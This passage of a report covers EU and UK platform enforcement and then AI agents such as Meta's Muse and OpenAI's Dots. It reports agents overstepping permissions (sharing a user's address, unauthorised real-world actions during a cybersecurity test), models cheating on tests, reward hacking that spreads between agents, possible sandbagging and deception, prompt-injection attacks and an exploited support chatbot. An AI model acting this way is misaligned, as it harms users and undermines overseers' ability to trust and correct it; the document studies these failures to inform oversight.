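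Ofcom's early fines were mostly against much smaller services than the Commission's were. In late 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks. 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom's authority in a US court, so even a small penalty can be hard to collect abroad.

On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, and the European Commission opened its own Grok case two weeks later. Both acted within weeks of the public outcry, which suggests that most of the delay in these cases comes after a regulator decides to act.

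### Whether enforcement is too slow, secretive and timid

Alaphilippe, who works for the research group EU DisinfoLab, thinks the Commission is afraid to use its own victories. The Commission announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon but did not publish the decision. EU DisinfoLab requested a copy in early January 2026, and later that month the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published the decision. When EU DisinfoLab asked why the Commission still had not published it, the Commission replied that doing so might make companies less willing to cooperate. It also would not say whether X had paid.

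Secrecy kept other platforms from using the decision to check their own archives, and kept researchers from checking the Commission's calculations. Companies need some protection for trade secrets, but the Commission can black out sensitive passages. Its list of cases now includes the decisions against both X and Temu, so it seems to have accepted part of the criticism.

It is harder to show that the Commission is politically timid. Donald Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, but the Commission still issued new findings against Meta in December. The two largest DSA fines both went to Chinese marketplaces, which is consistent with timidity towards American companies, but the unsafe products in those cases were also unusually clear evidence.

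A fair procedure requires some delay, since a company must have time to see the evidence and answer it, and a court may overturn a rushed decision. These requirements do not explain why the Commission took 31 months to reach preliminary findings about scam ads when Meta had described the risk in its own reports every year.

### Whether the DSA lets governments control speech

American critics make nearly the opposite complaint, and many call the DSA censorship. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) notes that the law has come under fierce attack in the United States.

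The fines so far give them little support. The Commission did not fine X for leaving up lawful opinions, and it fined Temu and AliExpress over illegal goods. The remedies at X would give the public more information about ads and make it easier to study what the platform promotes. The remedies proposed for TikTok would give users more control over their feeds.

The greater danger is that the duties are vague. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the July findings on Meta's addictive design rest on a weak legal basis. The DSA's general duty to reduce systemic risks does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so Meta could hardly have known that it had to switch them off by default. Morgan shares the concern about addictive design but sees the findings as an opening bid in a negotiation. Meta might accept the changes to avoid years of uncertainty,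 in which case no court would decide whether the Commission had the right to demand them.

Morgan's example concerns design, but the same vague duty covers risks to "civic discourse" and elections. A company that does not know how much false political content it may leave up has a reason to hide lawful posts to be safe, even without a removal order from the Commission. The Commission also investigates, accuses and decides in the same case, although the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

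Morgan proposes that the Commission first hold a public consultation and publish guidelines on systemic risks, as it has done for the protection of minors. Companies would know what to do, critics could object before anyone faced a fine, and later cases might go faster because less would be in dispute. But guidelines take time to write, and companies may redesign their services to comply with the wording without removing the harm.

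The Commission's investigation of Meta still covers disinformation and the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram. On visibility, the Commission is examining whether Meta wrongly showed people less political content, so it could end up requiring Meta to show more. Disinformation is more delicate because much of it is legal. How specifically the Commission tells Meta to handle false but lawful posts will be a much better test of the censorship charge than any of the three fines.

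## Evaluations and incidents involving AI assistants and agents

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both launched personal AI agents, which can send messages, fill in forms and buy things on a user's behalf. People downloaded Meta's agent, Muse, about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had started using Muse by the time Meta presented its third-quarter results, and that about a quarter of them used it every day. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building the capacity to serve over a billion people in the next few years.

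OpenAI first offered its agents, called Dots, only on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it began opening them to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, including those in Europe, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers and that Dots can connect to over 10,000 plugins for services such as Gmail and Instacart.

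Most people use Muse for free, and it costs Meta far more to run than a feed does. Meta plans to recover the cost by charging businesses a fee when Muse buys from them. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg predicts that Muse will eventually earn more per American user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps bring in. The fee gives Meta a reason to keep purchases quick. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta earns $4 on a $200 purchase and Muse handles a million purchases a month. If an extra confirmation screen leads users to abandon 5% of purchases, Meta loses $200,000 a month, while the mistakes the screen prevents don't appear in its accounts.

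### Permissions and approvals

People decide how to respond to what a feed shows them, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank card makes some of those decisions itself. A platform can still prevent some of the harm from a bad post by deleting it a day later. There is no equivalent remedy for a payment already made or an address that a stranger has already read. People therefore have to control an agent mostly by limiting what it may do in advance, or by approving or refusing its actions as they arise.

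Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, that checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and they can look through a log of everything it has done. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, OpenAI gives Dots built-in rules on when to ask for approval, and users can add their own.

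An agent that asks for permission more often is not always safer. Meta executives acknowledged in Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. If an agent asks 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is a mistake, the user sees one mistake every 50 days on average. Experiments on people who check automated decisions give little reason to expect the user to catch it. OpenAI says its Dots agents are now less likely to ask for permission a user has already given, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

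*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, gave the agent, Muse, permission to handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, and without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, again without Robb knowing.

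Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to Marketplace, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. His address was already in the pickup information, so Muse used it without asking again. Robb could have changed the setting at any time, but he thought Muse would ask before it accepted offers or shared personal details. He could have seen what had happened in the log, but only if he had thought to look.

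On another occasion, Muse proposed a price $100 below the minimum Robb had set. Meta admitted that this was an error. This problem is easier to fix than the first one, because ordinary software can block any offer below a set minimum. Deciding when a stranger should learn someone's address requires more judgment, though Meta could make Muse ask every time.

Withdrawing an agent's access does not erase its memory of what it has already read. For example, users cannot delete individual memories from a Dot and must delete the whole Dot to clear them. An agent that reads someone's messages also reads those written by friends and relatives, who never agreed to this.

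Companies other than an agent's developer also have some control over it, if they can recognise it. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, complaining that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent.

### Incidents at Meta and X

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI assistant that could solve Instagram users' account problems. Attackers discovered that they could take over somebody else's account by asking the assistant to link it to a new email address and receiving a security code there. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) explains that they first had to appear to be near the account's owner, which is easy to fake.

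Instructions for getting Meta's AI assistant to hand over Instagram accounts spread on Telegram on 31 May. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta changed the assistant that weekend and said on Monday that it had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, and some hackers claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta reacted within days of the publicity, but hackers had reportedly known about the flaw since March, so attacks had been possible for perhaps two months before Meta acted.

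The programmer Simon Willison (2026) blames the decision to connect the chatbot to a system that let it complete the entire account recovery process. Meta could have required other software to send the code to an address already on file, so that no conversation with the chatbot would have been enough to recover an account. People who have lost access to their old email would then need a slower route, perhaps with a human check.

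A human check failed in another incident at Meta that March. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the data included sensitive user information. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its incident scale.

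The agent only gave advice, and a person changed the access settings. Somebody with the relevant skills could have checked the advice before anyone acted on it. A rule that only people may carry out risky changes would not have prevented the exposure, but a second program that refused to open user data to a large group, whoever asked, might have.

At the end of December 2025, X made it easier for users to edit photographs on the platform with its AI assistant, Grok, and many asked it to undress the women in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised X, estimated from a random sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

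X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom and the European Commission opened their investigations that month, but most of the images in the estimate existed before either acted. X could have stopped Grok at any time by switching the feature off or refusing such requests, but moderators deleting individual images could not have kept up.

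### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Nobody can watch every action of millions of agents, so companies use AI to monitor them. The monitor reads what an agent does, and often the reasoning text in which the agent plans its next step. It can then block an action or alert a person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that its overseers can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

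*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight of AI might deteriorate. The AI Security Institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. The Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters all the more because developers cannot guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

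The Institute has also measured how often models break the rules of its cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system, using only permitted methods. All five models cheated in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test. When the researchers asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

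The AI Security Institute relied on an AI monitor to find the cheating, and it treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. The researchers checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but this check cannot reveal kinds of cheating that neither the people nor the monitor recognised. The Institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It thinks training matters a great deal, which is encouraging because developers control it.

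Tests of AI agents can themselves cause harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the Institute's security team noticed on 28 July 2026 that unusual data was leaving its research systems. The team discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do.

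Developers have had similar accidents and have sometimes taken months to notice or report them. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm another breach. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The writer counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half affected someone outside the company.

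The amount of work to supervise is also growing quickly. In November, the Institute's leaders wrote to the British prime minister that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents doing nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia. If checking work took a tenth as long as doing it, a ratio assumed here for illustration, each researcher would have needed 24 minutes a day for checking in January and almost five hours by November. The leaders warn that companies may have to leave the checking to other AI systems, whose mistakes could then affect the next generation of models. They acknowledge that they do not know how fast this will happen, and many of their figures come from the developers.

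### Cheating that spreads between agents

Monitoring one agent at a time may also miss what happens when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. Agents cheated by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually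 marked "accepted" or "rejected".

These are some of the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate had submitted code | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
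| After an AI reviewer had judged the teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump from 7% to 33% came mostly from one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

Testing agents individually can therefore underestimate cheating in a team. A manager who relied on the 7% figure would expect about one cheater in a team of 16, but there would be about 15 if every agent saw an accepted cheat. Catching the cheat does not fully solve the problem, because the code stays in the record, where other agents can see a method that works. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

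Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. When the record did not mark the cheat as accepted or rejected, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat. Once the record marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment without such marks, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

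Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. When the honest agents Vaid planted stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and those without one in 2%.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

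Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is strong evidence that models can avoid copying cheats they see, though Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every problem was a programming task that agents could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80% of the agents used the same model. The results apply more directly to teams of coding agents than to Muse, which runs on a separate virtual computer that other people's agents cannot reach. They may become more relevant to Dots, because OpenAI wants users to control teams of them.

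### From a laboratory test to a working service

In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Vaid, for example, could change a label from "rejected" to "accepted" and observe that cheating increased, an experiment that should not be run on customers' bank accounts. Laboratory tests can therefore show that a model is able to do something and identify what causes it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in a particular service.

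Testing can overstate or understate the problems a public service will have. The British testers switched off filters that a public service would have on, so their models may behave worse than the same models do for customers. But a service adds permissions, connected accounts and people trying to abuse it. Robb's trouble came from a permission he had misunderstood, and the Instagram takeovers came from the powers Meta gave its assistant. Someone who tested only the underlying models could easily have missed both.

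Laboratories also struggle to detect rare mistakes. After 84 runs without a cheat, the true rate of cheating could still plausibly be as high as 3.5%. If 2.5 million people use Muse each day and it takes ten actions for each of them (the second figure is invented), one serious mistake per 100,000 actions would mean 250 a day. Testers would need about 300,000 realistic runs without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

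A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could do badly on purpose, for example to appear less dangerous. Anthropic has made its tests more realistic by basing some on records of real work at the company, but admits that its methods for measuring models' awareness of tests are imperfect.

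The best evidence about a service would come from a random sample of what its agents do, but privacy makes this difficult. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts a user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. People have good reasons to want this, but it would prevent Meta's staff from checking a sample of Muse's work, so they would have to rely more on Sentinel and on users who report problems.

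### Evidence that developers can catch problems

Some companies have found serious faults before they could harm the public. Meta has paid outside researchers about $1.2 million for 64 security findings about Muse, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The largest payment was for a flaw that exposed conversations on test machines about four months before launch. Another researcher built a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its software now detects this attack and 100 variations of it, but it has not published an independent check or said how often the software blocks harmless pages.

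In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

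This is good evidence that AI companies do not always put growth first. OpenAI found a problem in testing, and its managers accepted a delay even though rivals release new models every few months. However, the delay was fairly short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case cannot show what the company would do if a fix took a year.

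### Outside evaluators and auditors

New arrangements give outsiders a closer look at such decisions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

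OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see its unreleased models and how it responds to incidents, as well as how models do in tests. This is an advantage over testing a finished model from outside, especially since developers now use their strongest models internally for months before release. But METR can only describe a problem and publish it, leaving the developer to decide what to do, whereas bank examiners work for the state, which can force a bank to change. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may also hesitate to criticise it harshly. METR now works inside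 both companies, so both may share any blind spot it has.

The AI Security Institute is a government body but has similar limits. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, it cannot approve or ban models. It gets access through voluntary agreements. In September, the Institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review. A British minister later said the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

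In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The commitments are voluntary. As with the audits under the DSA, an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. The audits could still be useful if the standards require companies to measure specific things, such as how often agents exceed their permissions and how long the company takes to notice.
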